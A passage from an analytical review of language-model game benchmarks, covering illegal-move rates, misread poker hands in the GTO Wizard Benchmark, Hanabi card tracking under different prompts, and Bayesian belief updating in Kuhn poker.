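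Li, Lu and colleagues state that every model, even the smallest version of Qwen3, consistently followed the rules and the output format, but they give no rate of invalid moves for any game. The prompt listed the legal moves in every game except Gomoku, in which players try to line up five stones. For Gomoku, it listed the occupied points, and any other point was legal.

Their prompt templates suggest that the models did not always give a valid answer at the first attempt. The templates for Mahjong, Reversi and Ataxx have a place for the model's previous invalid answers, and those for Gomoku and Fight the Landlord include a message about an invalid format. Under the hold'em prompt, an improper bet counts as a fold, so some of the recorded folds may have been failed raises. The published action frequencies do not show how often this happened, because each model's shares of folds, checks, all-ins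 and raises add up to more than 100%.

The results tables give a rough count of unfinished games. Li, Lu and colleagues dropped a game after two failed attempts, so the wins, draws and losses sometimes add up to fewer games than were scheduled.

| Game | Scheduled | Unfinished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahjong | 1,024 | 31 | 3.0% |
| Fight the Landlord | 1,152 | 10 | 0.9% |
| Two-player hold'em | 768 | 1 | 0.1% |
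| Five board games together | about 2,900 | about 20 | 0.7% |

Hold'em and Mahjong both hide information, but hold'em has the lowest share of unfinished games and Mahjong the highest, so hidden information doesn't explain the ranking. Mahjong's wider range of actions, including several ways to claim another player's discard, could matter, as could its prompt, which explains 80 scoring patterns. The 3% of Mahjong games left unfinished is only a sign of problems with the models or the software. It is not an illegal-move rate, because a game could also end when a model exceeded the 300-second limit for a decision or when a connection failed.

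Li, Lu and colleagues' results also look better because of what they excluded. They built a version for Go but left it out because models often broke down, ran out of time or made invalid decisions late in the game. They also excluded the "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B, whose long reasoning regularly hit the time limit in late Mahjong positions. Their statement that every model followed the rules therefore applies only to the games and models they kept.

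### Ludo: nothing hidden, and no list

Ludo is a race game with no hidden information, in which two to four players each move four pieces using a shared die. A player needs a six to bring a new piece into play, and a piece can finish only on an exact roll. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, April 2026) tested six models on 480 positions designed to pose particular choices. The prompt gave the rules, the positions of the pieces and the roll, but did not list the legal moves. The model replied with the number of the piece to move, and Jain and Kumar counted invalid replies before the harness replaced them.

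DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave invalid replies in fewer than 1% of positions. The rate was 4% for Qwen-Plus, 8% for Llama 4 Scout, 10% for Gemma 3 12B and 39% for Qwen2.5-7B. All six models were old at the time of the study, so these rates describe weak and middling models better than current ones.

Almost all of Qwen-Plus's trouble came from the rule that a piece cannot move if the roll would carry it past the finish. Qwen-Plus chose an illegal move in 43% of "overshoot" positions, where this rule applies to one of the pieces, in 3% of positions where the way was blocked, and in none of the other categories. Its average of 4% therefore depends on how many overshoot positions Jain and Kumar wrote. In a real game, such positions arise mostly towards the end, so a model with this weakness could play legally for a long time and then fail repeatedly.

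Qwen2.5-7B made no illegal moves in three categories in which the roll was a six, but made them in 28% to 68% of positions in every other category. Jain and Kumar take this as a sign that weaker models cope better with simple decisions. A simpler explanation is that even a careless choice is likely to be legal after a six, because a piece in its base may enter and most pieces on the track may move. A fair test would compare each model with a player that picks a piece at random in the same positions.

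Here too, how often a model replied illegally had little relation to how well it played. All six models matched the choice of a look-ahead search program in only 40% to 46% of positions, including the model with 39% illegal replies and the two with almost none.

### Why the rates differ

| Study and game | Date of the results | Help in the prompt | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and colleagues, Diplomacy | August 2025 | Partial list of orders | 6–14% of orders |
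| Li, Lu and colleagues, eight games | February 2026 | Full list, except in Gomoku | None given |
| Jain and Kumar, Ludo | April 2026 | Rules only | Under 1% to 39% of positions |
| Shadarevian and colleagues, new card games | April to September 2026 | Full menu of actions | 0–0.33% of moves |
| Gao and colleagues, Werewolf | July 2026 | Permitted kinds of action | 0.24% of decisions |

The lowest rates come from harnesses that had already computed most of what was legal. Llama 3.3 70B played in two of the studies. It never needed a replacement move in the card games, where it had a full menu of actions, whereas the Diplomacy engine rejected at least 6% of orders from the models reported on in that study. Knowledge of the rules cannot explain that gap, since Diplomacy is a published game with decades of commentary and the card games were new. The menu can explain part of it, as it did in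 the chess tests of Liu and colleagues. The rest probably comes from the form of the answer, because a Diplomacy player writes an order for every unit, and each order may depend on a second unit's position and on a border or coast.

In Ludo, models no longer get the help, but the answer remains simple. Strong models still make few errors, and error rates vary widely among the weaker ones.

The higher figures come from older models. Among these studies, only Shadarevian and colleagues tested models from September 2026, and they gave those models a complete menu of legal moves. The difference between their zero rate and the 6–14% from Diplomacy does not measure a year of progress, because the task changed along with the models. Measuring that progress would require running current models in the 2025 Diplomacy harness, with the same prompt and the same six opponents.

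In a few games, hidden information affects which moves are legal. In Kriegspiel, a form of chess, neither player sees the other's pieces. A player may try to slide a rook along a file without knowing that a pawn blocks it, and a referee then rejects the move and lets the player try another. Good players sometimes attempt a move just to find out whether it is legal, because they learn something about the opponent's position from the referee's response. A fair count of illegal attempts would therefore include only moves that the player could have ruled out from the information it already had, such as a second attempt at the same blocked rook move in the same position.

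## Do models correctly read the cards they are shown?

A model can misread its hand and still make only legal moves. For the *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, published in March 2026, Provost and colleagues looked for such mistakes in the reasons that models gave for their moves. GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, the best player among the models they tested, misdescribed about 2% of its hands, or roughly 100 in a match of 5,000. It typically mistook two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, or the reverse.

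Every prompt gave the model's own cards and the shared cards as short strings of letters and numbers. The model only had to state its own cards correctly in an explanation of one or two sentences, without having to remember or infer them.

Most of the mistakes began before the flop and persisted through the hand, although the prompt showed the same cards again at each decision. Provost and colleagues do not explain why. If the harness kept the model's earlier replies in the conversation, the model may have relied on its first description of the cards instead of the cards themselves. Otherwise, the same card text may have caused the same mistake each time.

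### How well the models played

At the benchmark's stakes, a loss of 16 big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100) equals 16 chips a hand. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's usual win rate at about 5 bb/100.

Luck can easily hide differences of that size, even over thousands of hands. The benchmark therefore uses AIVAT, a scoring method that estimates how much of a result came from luck and subtracts it. AIVAT has access to the opposing program's strategy, so it can replace the hand the program held with an average over all the hands it would have played the same way. A model that runs into a pair of aces then loses only what it would have lost on average against that betting. AIVAT also subtracts estimates of the luck in the cards dealt and in the program's random choices between actions. These corrections average zero in the long run, so they favour neither side. They cut the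 standard deviation of the scores to about a third, a reduction that would otherwise take roughly ten times as many hands. This saves a lot of money, since GPT-5.3's 5,000 hands cost $1,041.

The correction can turn a win into a loss. GPT-5.4 finished its match ahead by 29.05 bb/100 in actual chips. Averaging over the program's possible hands reduced this to 5.52. AIVAT then attributed 9.59 to the cards and 13.77 to the program's choices, which gives

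5.52 − 9.59 − 13.77 = −17.84 bb/100.

In May 2026, Li and colleagues reported results for two newer models that played the same program with an ordinary prompt. The ranges below are one standard deviation either way.

| Model | Source | Luck-adjusted bb/100 | Actual chips, bb/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Provost and colleagues | −136.2 ± 13.1 | −173.1 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Provost and colleagues | −57.5 ± 6.9 | −54.9 |
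| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Provost and colleagues | −30.8 ± 2.3 | −30.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Provost and colleagues | −20.4 ± 4.4 | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning | Provost and colleagues | −17.8 ± 3.7 | +29.1 |
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning | Provost and colleagues | −16.0 ± 3.0 | −26.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Li and colleagues | −17.0 ± 2.8 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning | Li and colleagues | −13.2 ± 2.5 | Not given |

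The last five models' results are too close to rank with confidence, but the improvement since GPT-4 is far larger than chance could explain. For comparison, Slumbot, the specialised program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, lost 19.4 bb/100 to the same opponent in 2022. A model that misreads one hand in fifty can therefore do about as well as a former champion, though the opponent may have improved since that match.

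In June 2026, GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* said that no major language model had won yet. Li and colleagues give no misreading rate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so the 2% figure describes one model from early 2026.

### Suited, or just a spade?

In the benchmark's notation, Ah6s means the ace of hearts and the six of spades. Poker players also use a shorthand that omits the specific suits, where A6s means an ace and a six of the same suit ("suited") and A6o means an ace and a six of different suits ("offsuit"). The letter "s" therefore means spades in the benchmark's notation but suited in the shorthand.

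Provost and colleagues print five examples of mistaken suits, and in all five the second card is a spade.

| Model | Cards | Model's description | What it said about the suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | Qd9s | Q9s | Nothing explicit |
| GPT-5.3 | Ah6s | A6s | "strong suited playability" |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | KhJs | KJs | "strong suited broadway hand" |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kh9s | K9s | Nothing explicit |
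| Claude Opus 4.5 | QcTs | QTs | "strong suited broadway hand" |

(A broadway hand consists of cards ranked ten or higher.) A likely explanation is that the model drops the first suit letter, which turns Ah6s into A6s, and then reads the remaining "s" as "suited". Provost and colleagues do not propose this, and five examples cannot prove it. But if the second card's suit had nothing to do with the mistake, the probability that it would be a spade in all five examples would be (1/4)^5, or about one in a thousand. The examples were not randomly sampled, which weakens the calculation, though there is no obvious reason to select for spades.

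Even if the explanation is right, models usually avoid this mistake. About 71% of two-card hands have different ranks and different suits, and a quarter of those would end in a spade, or about 18% of all hands. If all of GPT-5.3's errors fell among these hands, it would have misread about one in nine of them. The explanation also cannot cover every case, because Provost and colleagues report that suited hands were described as offsuit too, and the shorthand for offsuit hands ends in "o", which is not the initial of any suit.

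Checking the benchmark's logs could resolve much of this. If the notation causes the errors, those on offsuit hands should be concentrated in hands ending in a spade. Otherwise, they should be spread over the four suits.

The two examples that don't explicitly mention suits may not be misreadings. "K9s" could be a careless abbreviation for a king and the nine of spades. In the other three, the model counted the false suitedness as a reason to raise, so the mistake affected at least its stated reasoning.

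It probably did not change those three moves. In two-player poker, a player in the small blind would normally raise with an ace and a six, a king and a jack, or a queen and a ten in any suits. If the hand reaches the river, two suited cards make a flush about 6.4% of the time and two offsuit cards about 1.9%, so before the flop the difference is modest.

The effect of a misread card is much larger if the mistake persists after the flop. Suppose a model holds Ah6s but reads both cards as spades, and the flop brings two more spades. On that reading, it needs only one more spade from the next two cards for a flush, which happens about 35% of the time. It actually needs both cards to be spades, and the chance of that is about 4%. The misreading can therefore make a seriously bad call or raise look sound.

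### Wrong cards and impossible boards

Four more examples involve the wrong cards altogether. GPT-4 called its 8c7s "86s", getting a rank wrong as well as the suits. In another hand, it held a king and a four on a board of 2d6s5s5c5h. It described the board as five of a kind, which is impossible with only four fives in the deck, and expected a draw unless the opponent folded. The board actually held three fives, so the model's king could have decided who won.

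Newer models made similar mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro held the king and two of clubs on a flop of 5sQsJc, but described the flop as QsQsJc, with the same queen twice. It correctly said that its hand was suited and that two more clubs would give it a flush. It then claimed that one card would complete a straight, although a king, queen and jack need two.

Claude Opus 4.5 held 9d7s when the first four shared cards were 8d4c3sKs. It misread the eight of diamonds as the king of diamonds and so counted a pair of kings on the board. It also wrote that a six would give it a straight, which was false on both the real board and the misread one. It decided to check, which was reasonable because neither of its cards paired with the board in either case.

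In all three of these board misreadings, the model replaced a card's rank with another rank from the same board. This suggests that the model mixed up neighbouring items in the string, though three cases are too few to establish a pattern. Software could catch two of the errors without knowing the real cards by rejecting any description with a duplicate card or a fifth five.

Li and colleagues quote a more extreme case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but described its hand as an unpaired king and queen. They credit the example to the benchmark paper, but it is not among the nine examples in that paper's March 2026 version, so it is weak evidence that recent models still misread their entire hand.

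### What the explanations can and cannot reveal

The 2% figure is based on what GPT-5.3 wrote about its cards, and Provost and colleagues do not describe how they searched the text or whether they counted hands or individual decisions. A written mistake does not prove that the model chose its move using the wrong cards. GPT-5.3 reasons at length before it answers, so it may have used the right cards in its reasoning and misstated them only in its short explanation.

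A model's misreading of the suits or the board can also go uncounted if its one- or two-sentence explanation never mentions them. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 2%.

A wrong suit label can also distract from other errors. In the Kh9s example, Claude Opus 4.5 was in the big blind on the river and wrote that the opponent had checked to it. In the prompt's sample hand, the big blind acts first after the flop, so the opponent could not yet have acted. With 5, 7, 8, 9 and queen on the board, the model also named jack-ten and six-four as hands that would make a straight, although any six would make one. The suit label was probably the least important mistake, since no flush was possible.

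Automatic checking can cover far more text, but it introduces errors of its own. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven models play 1,000 hands at one table and compared their explanations with the game record. Their factual-accuracy score runs from 0 to 1. Naming the type of hand correctly counts for 35% of the score, stating the pot odds (the share of the final pot that a player must pay to call) within five percentage points for 25%, identifying draws for 20%, and not mentioning cards that are neither in the model's hand nor on the board for 20%.

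Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 0.74, and Kimi K2 the lowest, about 0.60. These scores are not rates of correct reading, because a model that never states the pot odds gets no credit for that part and cannot score above 0.75, even if it reads every card perfectly.

The check for absent cards is especially unreliable, because it also flags cards that a model thinks an opponent might hold. In one of Singla and colleagues' examples, Kimi K2 held the queen and jack of hearts on a board of 4h2h9d6h. The model said that it had a queen-high flush and was worried about an opponent with the ace or king of hearts. It was right about the flush, since it had two hearts in its hand and three on the board, and its concern about a higher flush was sensible. Singla and colleagues nevertheless call this a hallucination and say that the model needed another heart.

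The same check skips "As", the notation for the ace of spades, to avoid confusing it with the English word. It also covers only explanations given after the flop, but Provost and colleagues found that suit mistakes mostly began earlier. A more useful checker would separate a model's statements about its own cards from those about possible opposing hands, and would compare every claim of "suited" or "offsuit" with the actual cards.

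### Misread hands that look like bluffs

PokerBattle.ai, an online event in October 2025, produced a much larger collection of explanations. Nine models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4, played about 3,800 hands each over five days, and the organisers recorded the reasoning behind every decision. The poker player Victoria Livschitz analysed the record and, according to van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table*, found models that misstated their own hands, misread the board or gave the wrong bet sizes, and then used these mistakes to justify aggressive play. Llama 4 sometimes acted as if it held a strong hand when it did not.

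According to van der Hoeven, many apparent bluffs came from misread hands or wrong estimates of the chance of winning. A study that measures bluffing from moves alone can't distinguish these mistakes from deliberate bluffs, because the model bets a worthless hand in both cases. She gives no count of such hands, so the event shows that the problem occurred in several models but not how common it was.

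Singla and colleagues tried to separate deliberate bluffs from misread hands by asking another language model whether each explanation showed that the player had identified its hand as weak. Grok 4 made only six bets or raises after the flop with less than a 35% chance of winning, and the judge rated all six as deliberate. Six cases are too few to contradict Livschitz, but they show that a large bet on a weak hand is not in itself a sign of misreading.

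### How much of the loss comes from misreading?

Provost and colleagues think that misreadings probably explain some of the gap between the models and the program, but not all of it. Simple arithmetic supports them. GPT-5.3 lost 0.16 big blinds per hand on average. If the misread 2% of hands accounted for the whole loss, and it broke even on the rest, each misread hand would have had to cost it

0.16 / 0.02 = 8 big blinds.

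That is more than twelve times what a player loses per hand by always folding, which is hard to believe for mistakes that are mostly about whether two cards share a suit. If a player loses one extra big blind on average when misreading a hand, misreading explains 2 of the 16 bb/100. Nobody has measured the actual average loss, and a few large pots could raise it considerably.

Researchers could make a first estimate of how misreading affects results from the benchmark's existing logs, by comparing the luck-adjusted results of hands the model misread with those of similar hands it described correctly. A better experiment would give a model the same decisions twice, once with "Ah6s" and once with "ace of hearts and six of spades, different suits", and compare its moves. Li and colleagues' PokerSkill gives the model a computed description of its hand, but it also adds strategic advice and restricts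 the model's choices, so its better results may not come from correct reading alone.

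## Can models keep track of hidden cards from turn to turn?

A poker prompt normally repeats the model's cards at every decision. In Hanabi, players learn about their own cards gradually, from clues teammates gave on earlier turns, and the cards may have moved since. Language models from 2025 could partly keep track of this information, but they sometimes lost facts they had already written down. The number of points they lost as a result is less certain than it appears from the published scores.

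### How Hanabi works

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one in each colour (red, yellow, green, white and blue), with each stack running from 1 to 5 in order. Everyone holds their cards facing outwards, so players see every hand except their own. The 50-card deck has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in each colour. Players hold five cards each in teams of two or three, and four in larger teams.

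On each turn, a player gives a clue, discards a card or plays one. Giving a clue uses one of the team's eight clue tokens. The player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. A played card joins its stack if it is the next number needed. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when the team has no lives left or has finished all five stacks. If the deck runs out first, each player gets one more turn. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, up to 25.

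A clue also gives information about the cards it does not point out. Suppose Ana holds, from left to right, a green 4, a blue 1, a red 3 and a blue 2. A teammate gives the clue "blue", which marks the second and fourth cards, so Ana also knows that the first and third are not blue. Another teammate then says "1", which marks only the second card. Ana now knows this card is the blue 1 and plays it. The cards to its right move one place left, and Ana draws a new card into the last position.

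| Position | What Ana knows before playing | What Ana knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not blue, not a 1 | Not blue, not a 1 |
| 2 | Blue 1 | Not blue, not a 1 (moved from position 3) |
| 3 | Not blue, not a 1 | Blue, not a 1 (moved from position 4) |
| 4 | Blue, not a 1 | Could be anything |

If a teammate now says "2", the clue marks position 3, and Ana can work out that this card is the blue 2, which the team needs next. A player who forgot to move the notes along would conclude it was a 2 of another colour and might throw it away.

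Good players also remember what their teammates know, because a clue that repeats old information wastes a token. In a five-player game, each player has to keep track of what has been revealed about 20 cards.

### An experiment with three prompts

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models released by mid-2025. Every team consisted of copies of one model. Each model played the same ten shuffles of the deck at each team size from two to five players, for a total of 40 games per prompt. All three prompts listed the legal moves, but they differed in how much of the bookkeeping the software did.

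| Information in the prompt | Watson | Sherlock | Mycroft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What clues directly said about the model's own cards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What clues ruled out | No | Yes | Only in the model's own notes |
| What teammates know about their cards | Direct clues only | Direct clues and what they ruled out | Only in the model's own notes |
| Moves since the model's last turn | No | No | Yes |
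| The model's previous answer | No | No | Yes |
| Strategy advice | Brief | Detailed | Detailed |

In the Sherlock condition, the game engine lists the colours and numbers that each card could still have, based only on the clues. The model has to account for discarded cards and those in other players' hands. In the Mycroft condition, the model writes such a list itself for every player's cards, then sees it again on its next turn and has to update it. The prompt explains how cards shift after a play or a discard and includes a worked example.

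With the Watson prompt, models that reason at length before answering generally scored above 13, and the others mostly scored below 10. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 with the Sherlock prompt. Ramesh and colleagues estimate that experienced human players score roughly 18 to 23.

They then ran four of the strongest models in the Mycroft condition. Compared with their Sherlock scores, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 3.7 points on average, Grok-3-mini lost 2.1 and o3 lost 1.2. This brought the average score down to 11.3 for o4-mini and 14.9 for Grok-3-mini.

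The loss for o3 may be partly due to chance. If scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two averages of 40 games has a standard error of about 0.7. A loss of 1.2 would then be less than two standard errors from zero, while a loss of 3.7 would be more than five. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise than this because both conditions used the same shuffles.

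### How accurate were the models' notes?

For two of the models, Ramesh and colleagues also compared the notes with the engine's correct lists. They used five-player games from five of the ten shuffles and had o4-mini, on its high reasoning setting, rate each set of notes from 0 to 1.

| Rating | o4-mini | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of deductions | 0.325 | 0.571 |
| Use of earlier turns | 0.202 | 0.391 |
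| Consistency and completeness | 0.216 | 0.409 |
| Overall | 0.252 | 0.459 |

The judge was told to be "strict but fair" and chose each rating itself, so the ratings are not percentages of correct entries. The judge was also one of the two models under test. It rated its own notes lower than Grok-3-mini's, so there is no sign that it favoured itself, but a model that keeps such notes poorly may also be poor at grading them.

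The paper prints one graded example for each model, along with the correct lists, so readers can check the judge's work. Each set of notes lists the possible colours and the possible numbers for 20 cards, which makes 40 entries. In both examples, clues had narrowed down 22 of these entries.

In its example, o4-mini got 11 of the 22 entries right. It had 11 of the 12 colours but none of the ten numbers, because it wrote that every card could be anything from 1 to 5. The judge rated its deductions at 0.2, although half the entries were right. Grok-3-mini got 19 of the 22 right, and the judge gave it 0.8. The judge therefore ranked the two correctly but was much harsher on o4-mini. The judge also faulted o4-mini for failing to shift a teammate's cards after a discard, but nothing in the notes supports this, and they correctly list the teammate's new card as blue. A short program could have counted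 the matching entries exactly, without a judge.

In this example, nine of o4-mini's 11 errors concerned facts that it had recorded correctly on its previous turn, and those notes were in the prompt. For instance, it had written that three of its own cards could not be 2s. Five turns later, when it added a new clue about red cards, it listed 2s as possible again. The model still had access to the information but failed to carry it over from one list to the next.

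Grok-3-mini made all three of its errors because it lost track of one clue, which told a teammate which of their cards were 1s. The number of clue tokens left after each move shows that Grok-3-mini must have given this clue itself, on the first turn of the game.

### What do the lost points measure?

Poor memory may not explain all of the 3.7-point difference, because the Mycroft prompt also left out a statement of what teammates had been told about their own cards, which the Watson and Sherlock prompts both included. While designing the Watson prompt, Ramesh and colleagues had found that models gave redundant clues without this information. A model in the Mycroft condition can reconstruct it, since the prompt reports each clue as it happens, but the model then has to keep track of every other hand as well as its own.

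Comparing Mycroft with Watson suggests that this matters. o4-mini scored only about 0.6 points higher with the Sherlock prompt than with Watson, so its Mycroft score was about 3 points below its Watson score, even though the Watson prompt contained no deductions. Losing the engine's list of what clues ruled out cannot alone explain that gap. The missing information about teammates could, as could wrong notes that misled the model or the extra work of writing notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored slightly lower with Mycroft than with Watson, while Grok-3-mini scored slightly higher.

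A smaller test casts further doubt on the value of the engine's deductions. Ramesh and colleagues had Grok-3-mini play the same five-player shuffle ten times with each of several prompts. With a prompt from an earlier benchmark, it averaged 14.5 points when the deductions were included and 15.4 when they were left out. Ten games on one shuffle are too few to show that the deductions do harm, but this model showed no sign of depending on them.

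The amount of text also differs. Ramesh and colleagues measured this only for a small model they had trained, which read about twice as much per turn in the Mycroft condition as in the Sherlock condition and wrote about 30% more. The Mycroft format also requires the model to rate every legal move before writing its updated notes. A model that reasons privately first can work out the notes before it rates anything, but the format does not ensure this.

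In the Mycroft condition, every model except o3 scored lower with two players than with three or four. Poor tracking alone should produce the opposite pattern, because larger teams have more cards to track. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the result to inconsistent notes, which they think lower the score more in a two-player game. That is plausible, since there is no third player to correct a misunderstanding, but they did not test it.

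Finally, a model can have the right information and still not use it. In the graded example, o4-mini wrote that it was discarding a card because no clue would give a teammate a safe play, but two clues would have done so. One teammate knew that a certain card was blue. It was the blue 2, which the blue stack needed next, and the clue "2" would have identified it completely. Another teammate knew that a card was white and needed only to hear that it was a 1. The notes o4-mini had just written listed both cards' colours correctly. Its errors about numbers did not cause this mistake.

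A model can also play the right card while its notes contain an error. In another example from the paper, an unnamed model in the final round of a five-player game had just received a clue that its last card was green. It counted the green cards in the discard pile, on the stack and in other hands, concluded that the card must be the green 3, and played it correctly for the final point. But it also wrote in its notes that a teammate knew a certain card was not red, although it could see that the card was the red 1. Nobody could have known that, because clues in Hanabi are always true.

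A cleaner experiment would keep the Mycroft prompt but replace the model's notes with correct ones before each turn. If scores recovered, errors in the notes caused the drop. Otherwise, the cause would be how the model uses its notes or the effort of writing them. Even perfect notes of this kind would only list the possibilities, not how probable each one is.

### Legal moves that make no sense

Hanabi's rules let a player play any card at any time, so even a play that is certain to fail is legal. Ramesh and colleagues describe a model that played a green 5 when the green stack had reached only 2 and argued that this would raise the score by three. The prompt said explicitly that each stack had to be built in sequence, and the sum would be right only if a stack's score were the value of its top card regardless of order. The engine accepted the move and took away a life.

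They print a similar case in full. A model that does not reason at length before answering held a card identified as the yellow 5 when the yellow stack stood at 2. It wrote that the next card should be a 3, added that a higher card might be safe "in some situations", and rated playing the 5 at 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. The play lost the team one of its two remaining lives and removed the only yellow 5 from the game, so the yellow stack could no longer be completed. In the same answer, the model called a teammate's green 1 playable because the green stack was at 1, although that stack needed a 2.

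Ramesh and colleagues think that the model could not weigh conflicting instructions, and that the advice to save important cards such as 5s overrode its judgement. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because advice to save a 5 is a reason to keep it in hand.

The small open model Qwen3-4B misunderstood the game more thoroughly. On the first turn of a two-player game, when any 1 can start a stack, it reasoned that nobody could play a card because no stack existed yet. It also assumed that its teammate could see their own hand, which would make every clue pointless. It then told the teammate about their 3s, a legal clue that was no help at that stage. The prompt may have contributed to the first mistake, because it lists unsuccessful plays under "Illegal Moves" even though the engine allows them.

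Ramesh and colleagues do not report how common such errors were. They mention, also without rates, that GPT-4o sometimes gave invalid moves and that Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models sometimes broke the required format. They advise asking the model again until it gives a valid answer.

Software could find the clearest cases by flagging every play of a card that the clues given to the player had already shown to be unplayable. It should not flag gambles on unknown cards, because these are often sensible. For example, a team with lives to spare loses nothing by playing an unknown card on the last turn of the game.

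### Training a small model on rated moves

The models rated every legal move before choosing one, and Ramesh and colleagues published 560 games with these ratings as a dataset called HanabiRewards. They used about 6,000 positions from it, with ratings from o3, to train Qwen3-4B. For each position, the small model wrote 16 answers, and each answer received the rating of the move it chose. Training made answers with above-average ratings more likely.

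They tested the result on five new shuffles at each team size, so the model could not have memorised the deals.

| Condition | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock | 4.8 | 12.3 | 7.5 |
| Mycroft | 1.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |

The trained model beat GPT-4.1, the best of the models that do not reason at length, by about 4 points in the Sherlock condition. It came within about 3 points of o4-mini in both conditions.

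It is less clear whether the model got better at tracking cards. Training rewarded only good moves, not accurate notes, and nobody published a rating of the notes. The gap between the two conditions grew from 3.1 points to 4.0, although it shrank as a share of the Sherlock score. Ramesh and colleagues point to an improvement on EventQA, which tests models on the order of events in long texts. Accuracy on the longest texts rose from 37.2% to 43.6%. That suggests some general benefit, but answering multiple-choice questions about a text is a different task from updating a list of cards.

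Imitating stronger players also changed how the model played, but it still misread hands. In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to copy the answers of o3 and Grok-3-mini. On the same opening hand where it had made errors before, the trained model gave its teammate a good clue about their 1s, which led to a successful play on the next turn. But its answer included the false claim that the clue would mark exactly one card, when the teammate had two visible 1s.

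### Other Hanabi results and newer models

Scores for the same model vary a good deal between studies. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported an average of 6.0 for DeepSeek-R1 in two-player games. Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with their simple prompt and noted that *SPIN-Bench* did not give the number of games. Both studies gave the model a list of legal moves, so that help does not explain the difference.

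Average scores also depend on how lost games are counted. When a team loses its last life, Ramesh and colleagues count the points it had already earned, but Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, score the game as zero. They ran 100 games pairing DeepSeek-R1 with programs trained to play like experienced humans. In two-player games it averaged 5.4, or 9.9 when the prompt described the conventions such players use to convey extra meaning with a clue. The median was zero with either prompt, so at least half of the games scored nothing. The human games in their published dataset averaged about 23. Under this rule, a tracking error that leads to a third failed play reduces the whole score to zero, so the drop in scores in the Mycroft condition might have looked considerably larger.

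*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (November 2026), whose experiments include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, tested language models on a miniature "3×3" version of Hanabi. Models that chose their moves in text scored well below the 7.7 points that a program trained by reinforcement learning had reached, although they coordinated well in a simpler hint-giving game. Because the paper studied how agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners, the low scores could come from mismatched conventions as easily as from forgotten clues.

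## Do models' beliefs fit the evidence, and do their moves fit their beliefs?

Clues in Hanabi are always true, so players can use them to rule cards out. A bet in poker is weaker evidence, because it only makes some of the opponent's hands more likely. Studies from 2026 found that small and medium-sized models often stated beliefs far from what the evidence supported, and that their moves only partly matched those beliefs. Models that reason at length did better, but few of the tests included them.

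### Updating a belief in Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The opener may check or bet one chip. After a check, the other player may also check or bet. Anyone who faces a bet may fold or call it with one chip. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

Suppose a player holds the queen and the opener bets. Before the bet, the opener was equally likely to hold the jack or the king. In equilibrium, the opener bets a jack with some probability α of at most 1/3, bets a king three times as often, and never bets a queen. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on exploiting weak poker players, gives these frequencies, and Ganzfried (2021), in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games*, gives the same ratio. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

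P(king | bet) = (1/2 × 3α) / (1/2 × 3α + 1/2 × α) = 3/4.

The α cancels, so the answer is the same in every equilibrium in which the opener ever bets.

The three-to-one ratio makes the player with the queen indifferent between calling and folding. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so if *q* is the probability of a king, calling is worth

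2(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 2 − 4*q*.

This equals −1, the value of folding, when *q* is 3/4. A player holding the queen should always call if the opener bluffed with the jack more often than this value implies, and always fold if the opener bluffed less often.

A player who still says 1/2 after the bet has not updated. Total variation distance measures the error by adding up the differences between two sets of probabilities and halving the sum:

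½ × (|1/2 − 3/4| + |1/2 − 1/4|) = 0.25.

A quarter of the probability is therefore on the wrong card. A player who is certain of the king is also off by 0.25, so the distance measures the size of an error but not its direction. The figure of 3/4 assumes that the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. If the opponent bets with every card, the bet carries no information and the correct probability is 1/2.

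The same arithmetic can be used to check whether a move fits a belief. A player with the queen who thinks there is a 1/2 probability that the opponent has the king expects to break even by calling and to lose one chip by folding, so folding contradicts that belief. If the probability is 0.9, calling loses 1.6 chips on average, so the player should fold. A move with the highest expected value under a belief is called a best response to that belief.

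### How accurate were the stated beliefs?

In November 2026, Kingston and colleagues published a test of three open models, Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo, which have 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played Kuhn poker and four other small games. Leduc poker adds a shared card and a second round of betting. In Goofspiel, players bid cards for prizes at the same time. In Liar's Dice, players make rising claims about dice they can only partly see. In Dark Hex, each player tries to connect two sides of a board without seeing the other's pieces.

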